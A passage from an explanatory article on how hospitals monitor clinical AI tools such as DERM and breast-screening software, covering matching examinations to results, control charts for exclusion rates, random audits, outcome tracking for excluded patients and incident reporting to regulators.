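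The choice of time period matters even more. A chance of 0.2 in 10,000 lesions is one in 50,000 per lesion. If the hospital rated the risk per lesion, the likelihood score would be 1 and the total would be 5 instead of 20 for the same service. RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), from another English trust, advises staff to score how often something happens whenever they can identify a frequency. A hazard log should state the period and the number of patients used for each score.

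The two DCB standards may soon carry more legal force. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" them, and that future versions are likely to use a newer power to require compliance. According to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on improving the standards was due to close on 11 September 2026. Focus groups told NHS England that the current versions, which date from 2018, lacked rules on AI governance and needed stronger ones on monitoring after launch. For now, hospitals have to design much of that monitoring themselves.

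### Matching examinations to results

Suppose a breast screening service carries out 5,000 examinations in a month.

| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software gave a result | 4,350 |
| Staff or the routing program recorded an exclusion | 435 |
| The system recorded an error | 150 |
| Unexplained | 65 |
| Total | 5,000 |

The total number of examinations has to come from the X-ray machines or the appointments system. The software's log leaves out every examination whose images never arrived, so a total taken from it would make it look as if none were missing.

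The service should match each examination to its result as well as comparing totals, because the totals can agree even when a result is missing. This would happen if one examination had two results and another had none.

A member of staff then looks up each of the 65. A few may be harmless, such as test images or examinations entered twice. The others need a second human reader straight away, and the service needs to find out why they went missing. If 65 women a month got one reading instead of two, that would be 780 a year. About five of them would have cancer if the rate were similar to that in the German study of Vara MG, about six per 1,000 women.

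The 585 examinations with a recorded exclusion or error need a second check, because the recorded reason accounts only for the missing software result, and a woman is safe only if two people have read her mammograms. Before it issues the results, the service should list any of these examinations without two human reads and send them to a reader.

A monthly count is fine for a management report but too slow to protect patients. A breast service can run the comparison overnight, but an eye clinic should run it before each patient leaves. A skin clinic that uses DERM autonomously should run it before it sends any discharge letters.

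If the software stops completely, an alarm will detect it sooner than a comparison. When a clinic normally gets about three results an hour and cases arrive at random, the chance of no results in a given two-hour period is about one in 400, so two hours without results during a clinic justifies a call to IT. Staff could also send a marked test image through the whole chain each morning, if the manufacturer agrees and the image cannot enter a patient's record.

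### Charting the exclusion rate

Matching will not reveal patients who should have been excluded but were analysed by the software, because they have results like everyone else. A change in the exclusion rate may be a sign that such patients are being missed. For example, if staff stop asking about implants, they will record fewer exclusions.

The rate also varies by chance, and a control chart shows how much variation to expect. For a usual exclusion rate p and n cases a month, the limits are:

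p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With the London breast screening rate of 8.7% and 500 cases a month, the standard deviation is 1.26 percentage points and the limits are about 4.9% and 12.5%. A month with 25 to 62 exclusions is within them. If nothing has changed, about three months in 1,000 will fall outside the limits by chance. Each clinic should use its own usual rate, after checking that staff applied the criteria correctly during the period that rate is based on.

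An exclusion rate above the upper limit may mean that a camera is faulty or that new staff are being too cautious. A rate below the lower limit is more urgent, because the software may be assessing patients it should not.

The chart can be slow to reveal a moderate problem. Suppose staff start to miss nearly a third of exclusions, and the recorded rate falls from 8.7% to 6%. Each month would have only about a 15% chance of falling below the lower limit, so a signal would take about seven months on average. By then the software would have analysed about 90 excluded patients. A clinic can add an earlier warning, such as two of the last three months below 6.2%, which is two standard deviations under the usual rate. If the recorded rate averages 6%, about half of all months would fall below that line.

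Small clinics have a harder time, as the limits for the same 8.7% rate show:

| Cases a month | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 17.2% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

If a clinic has 100 cases a month, its staff could miss almost every patient they should exclude and the exclusion rate would barely reach the lower limit. The clinic could combine several months into each point on the chart, but would then wait longer for each point, or it could rely more on audits.

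Charting each common reason for exclusion separately also helps. In the clinic with 500 cases, implant exclusions might fall from ten a month to none because someone removed the implant question from a form. Total exclusions would drop from about 44 to 34, which is well within the limits, so a chart of the total alone would not reveal the problem.

### Auditing the accepted cases

The most direct way to find false accepts is to examine a random sample of the cases the software analysed. If an auditor checks 300 and finds no excluded patients, the true rate of false accepts is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. For any sample with no false accepts, the upper limit on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

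A rate below 1% could still mean up to 43 false accepts a month among the 4,350 examinations with a result. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no excluded patients. If the sample of 300 contains one excluded patient, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the clinic should find out how that patient was accepted.

The auditor needs evidence that the original check did not use. If the body-site field was wrong, reading it again will not reveal the error, but the referral letter or a photograph of the whole foot might. Some exclusions will still be hard to spot. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on their rate at about 1.25%.

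A clinic can check the riskiest cases in addition to the random sample. For DERM, these might be all the lesions that staff recorded on a hand, foot, finger or toe. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but the share of mistakes among those lesions is not an estimate of the rate for all patients.

NICE already requires regular monitoring of DERM's performance as a condition of its use in the NHS. It wants better evidence on the proportion of referred lesions that are eligible for DERM, so a clinic that keeps good exclusion records can also contribute to the national evaluation.

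### Tracking what happens to excluded patients

Audits and counts show whether patients took the right route. To find out whether they got good care, the hospital has to follow the excluded patients until they have a diagnosis or a clinician has ruled out disease. These are the most useful outcomes to record:

- the share whom a clinician assessed by the deadline
- the number of cancers, or cases of serious retinopathy, per 1,000 excluded patients
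- the time from the original referral or screening date to diagnosis
- how advanced the disease was at diagnosis
- disease that appeared after a clinician had cleared the patient.

The hospital should record the same outcomes for eligible patients. If excluded patients have a similar cancer rate but wait three weeks longer for a diagnosis, the delay is probably in the human pathway. If far fewer of them are diagnosed with cancer, they may be at lower risk, or the hospital may be missing cases. The share of excluded patients who were never examined will help show which is more likely.

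Waiting-time figures must include patients who are still waiting. Suppose 60 of 100 excluded patients see a dermatologist after 10 days, 30 after 20 days, and 10 have not been seen after 90 days. The average wait among those who have had an appointment is 13.3 days, but this leaves out the 10 people with the longest waits. A better summary is that 90% saw a dermatologist within 20 days and 10% had waited at least 90.

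Differences in disease rates take longer to measure. At six cancers per 1,000, the 435 women excluded in a month would include only two or three with cancer. Over a year there would be about 31, enough for the hospital to notice if it found only half of them, but probably not if it missed three or four.

Working backwards from diagnoses can reveal patients whom the software wrongly cleared. Each time the hospital diagnoses a melanoma, someone can check whether DERM assessed the lesion in the previous two years, what label it gave, and whether an exclusion applied. At ten minutes per check, a hospital with 120 melanomas a year would need about 20 hours a year. The search will miss patients diagnosed elsewhere unless the hospital can also use regional or national cancer records.

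### Who reports an incident, and to whom

If an audit finds that DERM cleared a mole on a woman's sole, staff first need to get her an urgent appointment and tell her what happened. They should then report the incident, even if the mole proves harmless, because the same error may have affected other patients.

The Royal College of Radiologists defines an adverse incident as an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected the treatment or diagnosis someone could receive. A wrong discharge that staff catch before the letter goes out can therefore count. The college advises departments to report incidents whether or not the supplier is involved, both through the hospital's own system, such as Datix, and to the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, through its Yellow Card scheme.

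| Who reports | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| UK hospital staff | The hospital's incident system and the MHRA | Harm, near misses, and effects on diagnosis or treatment |
| Users of DERM | Skin Analytics | Concerns about its performance |
| Users of DERM in the EU | The national authority where the event occurred | Adverse events |
| US hospitals | The FDA and the manufacturer for deaths, and usually the manufacturer for serious injuries | Events that a device may have caused or contributed to |
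| US manufacturers | The FDA | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |

US hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres have 10 working days to report, and manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days. Doctors' offices are exempt from these rules, so a family doctor who uses LumineticsCore can report a missed case voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, but doesn't have to. This is a weakness, because the device is meant for clinics with no eye specialist who might notice the error.

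The report should give the software version, the exclusion that applied, and the check that failed. If it records only that the AI missed a melanoma, the manufacturer may look for a fault in the model when the cause was a missing body-site field. The Royal College of Radiologists also encourages departments to share findings with other trusts, and its AI registry can help them find the ones using the same product.

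After one incident, a hospital may have to find every patient affected by the same fault. When Change Healthcare recalled its radiology software, it asked customers to list all the studies they had opened since installing the faulty version and to re-evaluate them, according to the FDA. A hospital can do this only if it knows when it installed each version. UK rules already require providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. But a hospital that installed a faulty version in November and recorded only the year might have to recheck ten extra months of examinations. Hospitals should therefore record the exact date, and do the same for software that reads skin and retinal photographs.
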